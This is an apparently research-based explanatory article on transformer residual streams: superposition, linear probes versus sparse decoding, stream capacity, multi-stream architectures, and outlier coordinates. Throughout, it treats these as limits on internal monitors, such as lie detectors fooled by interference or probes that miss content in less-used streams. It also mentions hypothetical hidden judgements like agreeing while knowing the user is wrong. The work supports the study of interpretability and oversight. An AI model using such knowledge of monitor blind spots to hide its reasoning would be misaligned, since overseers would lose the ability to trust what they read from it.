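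Such interference is useful to the network, because "December" is evidence of "Christmas", but it can cause systematic error in a monitor. Suppose 20 related features are active, each overlapping by 0.05 with the direction the monitor reads. Together they add 1.0 to the reading, as much as the feature it is meant to detect would. Twenty features in random directions would typically add or subtract only 0.07. A detector for lying might therefore respond to an honest conversation about fraud, and averaging its readings over the conversation wouldn't help.

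A probe can avoid some of this interference by reading along a different direction from the feature's own. Suppose "cat" writes along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe with vector (1, 0) picks up 0.6 from "happy", but one with vector (1, −0.75) reads 1 from "cat" and 0 from "happy". The second probe's vector is 1.25 times as long, so it picks up 25% more interference from unrelated features. Garg and colleagues show that a good probe direction can even be almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction, as long as it is nearly perpendicular to the other features. With more features than dimensions, no set of probes can cancel all the interference for every feature at once.

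### Linear reading and sparse decoding

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same claim. Features are linearly represented if the stream is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. They are linearly accessible if a dot product can recover those strengths, which linear representation does not guarantee.

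Linear readings can flag inactive features that sparse decoding rules out. For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third is active, with strength 1. The linear readings are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 flags all three. Sparse decoding instead looks for a small set of features that adds up to the whole vector. The third feature alone does this with a total strength of 1, while the other two together need 1.4, so a decoder that minimises total strength correctly picks the third.

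To read m features correctly for every possible combination of k active ones, a linear probe must allow for the case where all the overlaps have the same sign. Each overlap must therefore be below ε/k, where ε is the tolerated error. Random directions achieve this once the dimension d is around k² log m, and Garg and colleagues prove that no linear scheme can do much better. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change the required dimension by much. Sparse decoding needs only around k log(m/k) dimensions.

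*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a million concepts with 100 active at once, sparse decoding would need about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000. A typical stream has 4,096, which is between the two. The estimates are calculated with the unknown constants in the formulas set to 1, so they show the rough scale of the gap more than its exact size.

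Typical inputs need fewer dimensions than the worst case. Vompa proves that for any given set of active features, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough with high probability. For the same million features, with an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. That is still far more than 4,096, because the formula requires all million readings to be correct at once. In the earlier example with 100 active features, a monitor that looks for one feature has a 0.07% false-alarm rate, but applying that rate to all million features would wrongly flag nearly 700 of them.

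Sparse decoding requires finding the feature directions first, which is difficult. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known feature directions, withholding certain combinations of concepts from training and using them as the test set. With up to 500 concepts, a decoder that had learned its own directions labelled about 92% of the test cases correctly, compared with 83% for a linear probe. A decoder given the true directions reached about 97% even with 10,000 concepts. But at 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and the advantage over linear probes disappeared.

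The gains on real models are small so far. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse decoding classified text with an average accuracy of 95.8% over eight datasets, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder, which uses a trained network to estimate the active features in one pass. These tests used familiar combinations of concepts, where linear probes do best. A lie could be harder for a probe to detect in a setting that its training data never covered, but no public benchmark tests new combinations of concepts in natural text.

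### Computing without unpacking

A model can compute with features while they are in superposition, without fully decoding the stream first. *Toy Models of Superposition* includes a network that computes absolute values this way. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a single layer that takes many yes-or-no features in superposition and computes, for each pair, whether both are active. The layer produces many more new features than it has neurons, and writes them out in superposition too. The stream could therefore contain a judgement such as "the user is wrong and I am agreeing" without any one neuron representing it.

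Models may also read features better than probes do. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding. A model that did this could use features packed too densely for any single linear reading to recover. The proof does not establish whether trained language models decode this way.

### Wider streams

Interference should shrink as models get wider. Liu and colleagues trained a version of the toy model in which some features are much more common than others. When the network represented all the features, the average squared overlap between the well-represented ones fell in proportion to 1/d as the width d increased, and the loss fell at about the same rate.

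They then measured overlaps in the unembedding matrices of language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between token directions again fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the models' loss that depends on size fell as d to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats this as support for a link between superposition and loss, but says the mechanism has not yet been established. Loss also depends on the processing in a model's layers, which the toy model leaves out.

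With 1,000 active features, widening the stream from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions would halve the standard deviation and cut a reader's false alarms from 16% to about 2%. This assumes the number of active features stays the same, but a larger model may well use more. Tokens are also an imperfect stand-in for concepts in the middle layers. In the toy model, rarer features had larger overlaps than common ones, so monitors may be less reliable if the behaviours they are meant to detect are rare in training text.

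### Features that lie on curves

Some features need more than one direction. For example, a language model may represent the months as points on a circle. A probe along the line from January to July would give April and October the same reading, so telling them apart would require a second direction.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a more elaborate case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When text has a fixed line width, the model must work out whether the next word still fits, so it keeps a count of the characters in the current line. A linear probe on the stream after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in this count. That result alone would suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

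The average stream vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Ten features each cover a stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters. The stretches overlap, and usually two features are active at once. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions worsened much more at line breaks than elsewhere. Replacing the subspace's contents with the average for a different count changed where the model chose to break the line.

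A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct with vectors of similar length. A straight line would need some very long vectors to keep 150 values far enough apart, and normalisation removes most of the benefit of length. A curve also lets the model compare two quantities by rotation. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for line width so that it lines up with the curve for the current count, at a small offset. The dot product then peaks shortly before the line is full. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would just multiply the two and would have no such peak.

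A linear reader that follows one direction flattens this curve, so it recovers the approximate count but loses much of the shape that the heads use. Training a separate probe for each of the 150 counts recovers more, though the typical error is still about five characters. Each probe also gives a weak response to counts far from its own, because a curve with this many bends can't fit into six dimensions without distant parts overlapping.

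Probing also requires knowing what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes but made little progress, because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They found the curve after an automated search identified the ten features.

### Doubts about features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent features as directions. Its strong form applies to every feature a model uses, so features represented as circles or curves are evidence against it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists further counterexamples, including spirals for numbers in three language models and concentric shells for token positions in an older type of network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for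 transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well.

A curve may still fit a broader reading of the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the hypothesis allows a model to encode meaning in an angle, as long as intensity scales linearly. The ten character-count features fit this description, since each is a direction and together they approximate the curve. However, a monitor would need to find and combine all ten.

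The weak form, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind is meaningful only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The information was there all along, but the researchers had first probed for the wrong categories. A failed probe for "deception" could likewise mean that the model uses different categories.

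It is also uncertain whether a model has one correct set of features, because the same vectors can often be written as sums of different directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a partial answer by comparing features to words in a dictionary. Under its assumptions, any dictionary with one word fewer that still describes every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for at least one situation. This sets the most economical description apart, but it doesn't guarantee that a training method will find that description or that "lying" will be one of its words.

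The doubt most relevant to monitoring is that rare properties may not have linear representations. Lee and colleagues report a study of the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations between words that often appear together, such as countries and their capitals, but none for relations between words that rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives.

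## How much the stream can carry

Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory, or to the bandwidth of a channel. Bandwidth here can mean how many bits the stream can store, how many features a reader can tell apart in it, or how many items the model can keep track of at once. These quantities differ enormously, and a channel with plenty of storage can still fail to keep ten list items apart.

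### Storage

A stream that stores each of its 4,096 coordinates as a 16-bit number can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits at every position and layer. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A stream vector therefore has room for roughly 3,900 tokens, while a monitor that sees only the output receives at most about 17 bits per token.

The 65,536 bits are an upper limit, because they count every pattern the numbers could form, including those that never occur. The model computes the stream from the tokens so far, so at the tenth token the vector can carry at most about 170 bits of information about the text. Rounding also limits what the stream can carry, because in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a write smaller than about 1/500 of a coordinate's current value leaves that coordinate unchanged.

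Interference sets a tighter limit by restricting how many features readers can tell apart. In the earlier example, 100 of a million features are active, and specifying which 100 takes about 1,470 bits, or roughly 2% of the storage.

### Demand for space

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, there are 25 layers on each side, so for each dimension about 100 neurons may already have written to the stream and another 100 have yet to read from it. With 4,096 dimensions, that makes about 410,000 neurons on each side, before counting attention heads. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the stream's bandwidth must be in very high demand and that the neurons communicate in superposition.

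The number of neurons overstates the demand at any one token, since not all of them are active. Many recent models also divide each MLP into experts and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information.

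This demand may be why some neurons and heads appear to erase old content, as described earlier. A head may be erasing content if the matrix that turns what it reads into what it writes has a large negative eigenvalue. Suppose this matrix turns a message v into −λv, and the head gives a share α of its attention to the current token. Counting only what it reads from that token, the head leaves (1 − αλ)v in the stream. With α = 0.9 and λ = 1, a tenth of the message remains. With λ = 2, the message is left at 80% strength with its sign reversed, so a probe would read the opposite of what an earlier component wrote.

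### Crowding in a list

GPT-2 small provides a direct example of a channel running out of capacity. Merullo and colleagues gave it prompts that name several objects and then repeat all but one in a different order and sentence format. The model had to supply the missing object. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The inhibition heads from the John and Mary circuit were highly active on this task and lowered the mover head's attention to the objects that appeared twice.

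With two names, a vector along one direction could steer the mover head to either. With more objects, it could steer the head to the first or the last but not to each one in between. Merullo and colleagues therefore took one direction from each of three inhibition components and tested a grid of points in the three-dimensional space, recording which object the mover head attended to most. The space divided into regions that corresponded to positions in the list, and the regions for the middle objects were wedges. With around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

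They then set the three components to the region for the correct object. Accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-object lists. The improvement often exceeded 20 percentage points, but it shrank on longer lists.

The intervention can't improve the model in practice because it requires knowing the right answer's position, but it helps distinguish two causes of failure. On short lists, the channel has a clear region for each object, but the model often fails to reach the right one. On long lists, the regions become hard to separate.

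The limit is how finely the model can write to this channel and read from it, not storage, since three 16-bit coordinates have 48 bits and telling ten objects apart takes fewer than four. This limit applies to three of 768 dimensions in one small model, so it doesn't show that the whole stream is full. When the model fails to name an object, a probe might still find it elsewhere in the stream.

### Squeezing the stream to 40 numbers

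Some engineers train models over ordinary internet connections, with successive layers on different computers. Each computer must send its stream vectors to the next, a total of 8 mebibytes for 1,024 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) cut this traffic by a factor of up to 100 and reported no loss of performance.

Their method makes the attention and MLP layers write within one shared subspace of k dimensions. The stream at each position is then

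x = e + p + Uc

where e is a fixed token embedding, p is the position vector, c is a list of k numbers, and U is a matrix that every computer holds. The sender transmits c and the token's identity, and the receiver rebuilds x exactly. When Ramasinghe and colleagues confined the token embeddings to the subspace as well, performance suffered, so the model still needs the wider space to represent its tokens.

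They chose this approach because ordinary training already concentrates layer outputs in relatively few directions. They measured this using the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared gains divided by the largest squared gain. It fell sharply while they trained an uncompressed model with 2 billion parameters. But the stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. A matrix with one gain of 10 and 99 gains of 1 uses 100 directions but has a stable rank of about 2. Weak directions can still matter, as the inhibition heads' channels in GPT-2 small show.

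In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) trained models with the subspace method and with their own method, and both raised the loss. Their method, also called ResBM, lets every layer write anywhere in the stream and compresses the stream only where it passes between computers. At 100-fold compression, the sender keeps the first 40 of the stream's 4,096 coordinates. A small network reduces the last MLP's output to 40 numbers, which the sender adds elementwise to those coordinates. A second small network expands the result for the next attention layer. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats, over an uncompressed model.

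| Model size | Compressed boundaries | Training tokens | Subspace Networks | ResBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 7 | 5 billion | +0.43 | +0.25 |
| 3.5 billion | 15 | 9 billion | +0.45 | +0.30 |
| 8 billion | 6 | 11 billion | +0.19 | +0.15 |

A rise of 0.15 nats in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 14%, and a rise of 0.45 lowers it by 36%. For the two smaller models, the Subspace Networks gap was still growing during training, while the ResBM gap stayed roughly constant. The finding is more credible because Aboudib and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method, used the original developers' code and also report a drawback of their own design.

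Narrowing the stream may hurt performance partly because training through a bottleneck is difficult. Aboudib and colleagues also tested SWARM, an older design that differs from ResBM only in sending the whole stream through the small networks, whereas ResBM passes some coordinates directly. With seven boundaries and a standard training algorithm, SWARM barely learned. A narrow stream can therefore do badly in one design even when the same number of coordinates works in another.

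Subspace Networks and ResBM both train the model with compression in place from the start. Their results show that a model can learn to work with about 40 numbers per token at each boundary, but they don't show that an ordinary model's stream contains so little. Ramasinghe and colleagues say that activations lack inherent redundancy and that compression errors accumulate over layers. Each token has its own 40 numbers, so about 41,000 numbers still cross each boundary for a text of 1,024 tokens, and later attention heads can combine them.

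Such a boundary is an attractive place for a monitor because everything the later layers receive from a position passes through 40 numbers, plus the token's identity in Subspace Networks. But ten active features in random directions would cause about as much interference in 40 dimensions as 1,000 do in 4,096. In ResBM, the next attention layer also reads a nonlinear expansion of the 40 numbers, so a linear probe at the boundary could miss information that the layer can use.

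### Four streams instead of one

Hyper-connections, the design behind DeepSeek-V4's parallel streams, give the model more room. One step of the network is

X′ = BX + C F(AX)

where X has one row for each stream, F is the layer's computation, and A, C and B hold the weights for reading from the streams, writing to them and blending them. Four streams of 4,096 coordinates have 262,144 bits of storage. The mixed input AX still has only 4,096 coordinates, so each layer reads a vector of the usual size.

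The original version put no limits on B. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that in a 27-billion-parameter model, the blending matrices of successive layers could together amplify a signal about 3,000-fold, which made training unstable. Their manifold-constrained version requires the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones before the layer's output is added. With this constraint, the maximum amplification fell to about 1.6-fold.

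The 27-billion-parameter model ended training with a loss 0.021 lower with four constrained streams than with a single stream. The four-stream version also scored higher on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues report. The score rose from 46.7 to 53.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 78.5 to 80.5 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Training took 6.7% longer.

Quadrupling the storage lowered the loss by 0.021, while cutting the traffic between computers a hundredfold raised it by 0.15 to 0.45. This comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but it suggests that an ordinary stream has more than the minimum room it needs, and that adding more helps to a limited extent. Some of that benefit may come from the new connections between layers instead of the extra storage.

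Several developers now use wider streams. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four streams and a modified form of the constrained design. Zhao and colleagues also point to Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams but no blending between them, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has four branches.

### Which stream to tap

If the streams blended thoroughly, a monitor could read any one of them. Suppose a message v starts in one of two streams, and each blend moves 20% of each stream's contents to the other. After five blends, the streams hold 0.54v and 0.46v. If each blend moves only 1%, the stream that started without v holds about 0.05v after five blends, and a probe on that stream would probably miss the message.

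Trained models often behave more like the second case. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that in mHC and two related designs, the learned blending matrices leave each stream nearly unchanged. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blends its streams mainly in the lower half of the network.

It is less clear whether one stream carries most of the information. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* found that both signal and interpretable features concentrate in a dominant stream, in models with 120 and 360 million parameters. A monitor reading that stream would capture most of this information. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) used the design to adapt existing models and found limited evidence of a dominant stream. The stream that mattered most for the answer varied with the prompt.

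Zhao and colleagues found that the streams read most in DeepSeek-V4-Flash change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 had the largest reading weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the lower half, and streams 2 and 3 had the largest at 36 of the 42 in the upper half. Of all sublayers, 38% read most from one stream and wrote most to another. The streams also carried different content, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 after the first layer.

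Less-used streams can matter for particular tasks. When Zhao and colleagues restricted each write to its two most heavily weighted streams, the model's score on GSM8K fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed at 85.4%. A monitor that ignored the weaker streams might therefore do well on simple factual questions but miss information the model needs for multi-step reasoning.

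Similarity between streams is also a poor guide to which one to monitor. *Ablate and Rescue* set pairs of streams to zero in a 781-million-parameter model, then restored one stream of each pair. Streams 1 and 3 had relatively similar contents, but restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 undid 67%.

Because B is constrained so that each column adds up to 1, blending leaves the sum of the streams unchanged. Each layer then multiplies its output by the total of its write weights, which are never negative, and adds the result to the sum. The sum is therefore a single vector that receives every write, and it behaves like an ordinary residual stream with rescaled writes. In practice the columns add up to 1 only approximately, so small errors build up with depth.

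However, each layer reads a mixture of the streams, not this sum. If one stream contains v and another contains −v, the two cancel in the sum, but a layer that reads mainly the first stream still receives v. A monitor could detect v by reading all four streams, which together have four times as many coordinates as the sum. It could also read the mixed input AX, but the mixture differs at each of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 86 sublayers, so a probe trained on one might not work on another.

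The choice of stream would matter even more if developers trained different streams towards different objectives, as *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) does.

### Separating working notes from answers

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, divided the stream into two parts with different roles. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream, D, but can only add to a protected stream, C. By the end of training, the model produces its output from C alone. The scratch stream has memory clearing built in:

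D′ = D − β(k·D)k + new content

Here k is a learned direction and β controls how much the layer erases. If k has length 1 and β is 1, the layer erases all the old content along k. After each update, the layer copies the scratch stream to C through another learned map, and a gate controls how much it copies.

Vemula designed this split to test an explanation for unusually large coordinates, and it did not measurably improve performance. At 160 million parameters, the split model and the standard one both reached a perplexity of about 41, although the split model had about 7% more parameters. At 290 million parameters, all the versions Vemula tested had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7.

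The split would still affect what a monitor can detect. A probe on C reads what the model uses to produce its answer, but could miss intermediate work that never reaches C. A probe on D could catch that work, but only if it reads the stream before a layer erases the relevant direction. Each layer's input is D plus a small share of C, so a monitor reading that input has access to both.

Vemula also describes the Dual-Stream Transformer, in which attention updates one stream, the MLPs update the other, and the model produces its output from both. A monitor that read only the attention stream would not directly read what the MLPs write.

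## Coordinates with unusually large values

Trained transformers develop a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest, although their design gives no reason to expect this. Vemula split the residual stream to find out why these coordinates develop.

### Why no coordinate should stand out

Suppose an engineer takes a trained model and rotates every vector in its stream with a matrix Q, so that x becomes Qx. To compensate, the engineer applies the same rotation to every matrix that writes to the stream and the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, to every matrix that reads from it. A component that used to receive Mx now receives

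(MQᵀ)(Qx) = Mx

and the model's output is the same as before. In the four-dimensional example, a suitable rotation turns a = (½, ½, −½, −½) into (1, 0, 0, 0). The French message then occupies one coordinate instead of four, and component C still reads 4.

Since all the rotated versions work equally well, there is no reason for a feature to line up with a single coordinate. It should spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each, or roughly 3% in a stream of 1,280 dimensions. A coordinate system whose axes behave differently from random directions is called a privileged basis, and by this argument the residual stream shouldn't have one.

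Real models do not fit the prediction. While working on storing language models in fewer bits, Tim Dettmers found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for what breaks the symmetry.

### Ruling out causes

In one study of a model with 200 million parameters, a coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates were outlier dimensions.

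Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how far extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For the coordinates xᵢ of one token's vector, with mean m, it is

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − m)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − m)²]²

If features have random directions, the coordinates follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A higher value implies a privileged basis, though a value of 3 doesn't rule one out. Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. In a vector of 1,280 coordinates that otherwise follow a bell curve, a single coordinate at 20 standard deviations raises it to about 74. Elhage and colleagues found that the model's kurtosis was far above 3, and that it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

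Elhage and colleagues tested layer normalisation as a likely cause of the outliers, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They trained a model with a version that only divides by the vector's overall size and applies one shared scale, which works identically in any rotated coordinate system. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were at least as extreme.

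Rounding seems unlikely to be the cause of the large values. It can erase a small write to a large coordinate, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model as described above, the loss barely changed.

They then trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the layers and the stream. One model used the same rotation for every layer, and another used a separate rotation for every read and write. Both performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared once the vectors were back in the coordinates the layers computed in. With separate rotations, only slight traces remained. The outliers therefore seem to develop when many layers compute in the same coordinate system, and the model can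 perform well without them in the stream.

That left Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training, as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved this.

### How the optimizer favours some axes

Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. On the first step, this makes every weight with a nonzero gradient move by the same amount.

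Adam's path depends on the choice of axes. With two weights and a gradient of (4, 3), for example, gradient descent moves parallel to the gradient, while Adam moves parallel to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves parallel to the gradient too.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tests whether Adam's training depends on the choice of basis inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the attention scores unchanged. The experiment used pairs of transformers that initially differed only by such a rotation. Each pair continued to behave identically when trained with gradient descent, but diverged at the first step with Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56% of their size.

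A more direct test compared two training runs of a 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories, one with Adam and one with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam but stayed near it with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026) cites this comparison as evidence that extreme magnitudes are mainly a by-product of optimizers like Adam.

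He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found that the optimizer isn't the only cause. They tried SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system which adapts during training. In a model with 125 million parameters, SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved the model's predictions. (Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so these figures aren't comparable with the ones above.)

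Removing the usual normalisation layers also helped. He et al. designed a block without them that keeps training stable by other methods. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with over 600 in the standard design, and the loss was about the same. This is compatible with the result from Elhage et al., who removed only the parts of normalisation that treat coordinates differently and kept the division by overall size. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from the combination of normalisation and an optimizer that adapts each weight separately.

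### Massive activations and residual sinks

More recent work separates two kinds of large value. Massive activations are extreme values at a few tokens, usually the first token or punctuation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition, under which these values exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median. Residual sinks are coordinates with large values at most tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found them in all four open models it compared.

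| Model | Massive activations | Residual sinks | Relevant design feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes, above 1,000 at the first token | Yes | Standard attention |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Standard attention |
| Qwen3-Next | None prominent; largest value 38.5 | Yes | Learned gates on attention outputs |
| GPT-OSS | No | Yes | Learned parameters that absorb unused attention |

The design features in the last column explain the difference. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. Many such heads attend to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Qwen3-Next can instead turn down a head's output with a gate, and GPT-OSS has learned parameters that take up the spare attention.

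*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations make the first token suitable for this purpose. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers always apply the same linear map to it. This pushes its vector towards a direction that one or two early MLPs amplify enormously. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced a massive activation when they came first. The value then stays in the stream through most of the network, until one or more late layers write a nearly equal value with the opposite sign.

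At these tokens, normalisation preserves the few massive coordinates and shrinks the others almost to zero. The next component therefore receives nearly the same vector regardless of the text. The keys computed from that vector are also nearly constant, and heads can learn to attend to them by default. A probe on the normalised stream would recover little information about the text from such a token.

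Residual sinks also work through normalisation, but they do so on most tokens. A large coordinate weakens all the others, just as B's write weakened A's message in the four-dimensional example. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, coordinate 304 was large at every token, and its learned scale after normalisation fell as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most others. The coordinate therefore controls the strength of other signals while passing on almost none of its own value.

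### Useful, but replaceable

Vemula split the stream to test whether massive activations arise only because one stream has to hold both working notes and the answer. If so, they should not have formed in a protected stream for the answer, but they did at both model sizes. Vemula concludes that they probably serve a function, which contradicts the view in *S2D* that their size is an artefact.

Experiments by Qiu and colleagues support the view that these large values serve a function. In a 2-billion-parameter model, limiting stream values to 100 made training fail, and limiting them to 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. But other mechanisms can serve the same function. When they added a small learned gate after each normalisation layer in a model with gated attention, the largest value fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell by 0.006.

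Sun and colleagues reached a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a second normalisation at the output of each block reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 and perplexity from 10.1 to 9.8, while attention sinks remained about as common. So although a standard transformer uses its extreme values, it can be modified to work without them. The best modification is less clear, because replacing normalisation with a function that handles each coordinate separately left perplexity about the same for Sun and colleagues but raised the loss by 0.259 for Qiu and colleagues.

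### How training selects a coordinate

Which coordinates become outliers depends on the random seed used in training, not on anything about the coordinates themselves. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different seeds, and none of the three largest coordinates at the attention sink in one version were among the top three in another. Within a run, the largest coordinates are determined early. In one version, the final top three held the first three places from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training.

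Large coordinates have to grow despite weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In Pythia-410m, the gradient's direct push was about a hundredth of what was needed to offset this shrinkage. Adam's division made the push strong enough by amplifying small but persistent gradients. This helps explain why the optimizer matters, though McClendon and colleagues could not determine why some large coordinates stay large while others shrink.

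Sun and colleagues found that the peak size of a massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so four times as much decay would about halve the peak. Removing weight decay tripled the largest value, to 12,275.

McClendon and colleagues also cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on a trillion tokens without Adam. It did not develop the usual outliers, so outliers can be avoided well beyond the scale of the children's-story experiment.

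### Outliers that favour common words

Many large coordinates in the last layer have a different role. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each model had between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates whose typical value ranked in the top 1% of all values. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers.

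In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier coordinates to zero reduced next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Without the outlier coordinates, the model chose common words less often, so the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When only the outlier coordinates were kept, accuracy fell to 4.7% and "the" became by far the most frequent prediction.

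The effect comes from the unembedding matrix, where common words tend to have larger entries in these coordinates, so large values there raise those words' scores. When the context calls for a rarer word, the other coordinates can outweigh them. Five of the eight models followed this pattern consistently. Removing the outliers barely affected accuracy in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, and StableLM-12B predicted fewer different tokens without them rather than more. So in most models, the size of a last-layer vector may partly reflect whether the next word is common.

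### What large coordinates do to a probe

A privileged basis does not by itself help a linear probe trained with the usual L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by penalizing the sum of their squares. If the stream vectors rotate from x to Qx, rotating the probe's weights from w to Qw gives the same scores and the same penalty. Training therefore finds an equivalent probe in any rotated coordinate system, whether or not the feature lies along an axis. An L1 penalty, which adds up the weights' absolute values, does depend on the axes. For example, the weights (1, 0) have an L1 penalty of 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees raises it to 1.41.

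Large coordinates distort other measurements more seriously. Suppose three texts have these stream vectors, with a residual sink in the first coordinate and a message in the other three:

- Text 1: (20, 1, 1, 1)
- Text 2: (20, −1, −1, −1)
- Text 3: (24, 1, 1, 1)

Texts 1 and 3 carry the same message, and text 2 carries the opposite.

| Texts compared | Distance | Cosine similarity | Cosine without the first coordinate |
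|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (opposite messages) | 3.46 | 0.985 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 (same message) | 4.00 | 0.9999 | 1 |

Text 1 is closer in distance to text 2, which has the opposite message, than to text 3. All three are nearly identical by cosine similarity. A probe that reads along (0, 1, 1, 1) still distinguishes the opposite messages, giving 3, −3 and 3. If it reads the stream after normalisation, however, its reading for text 3 is 17% weaker than for text 1 because text 3 has a larger sink.

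Real models can be even more lopsided. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found a coordinate in the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model, that averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. In two of the model's layers, a single coordinate contributed over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were generally not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions.

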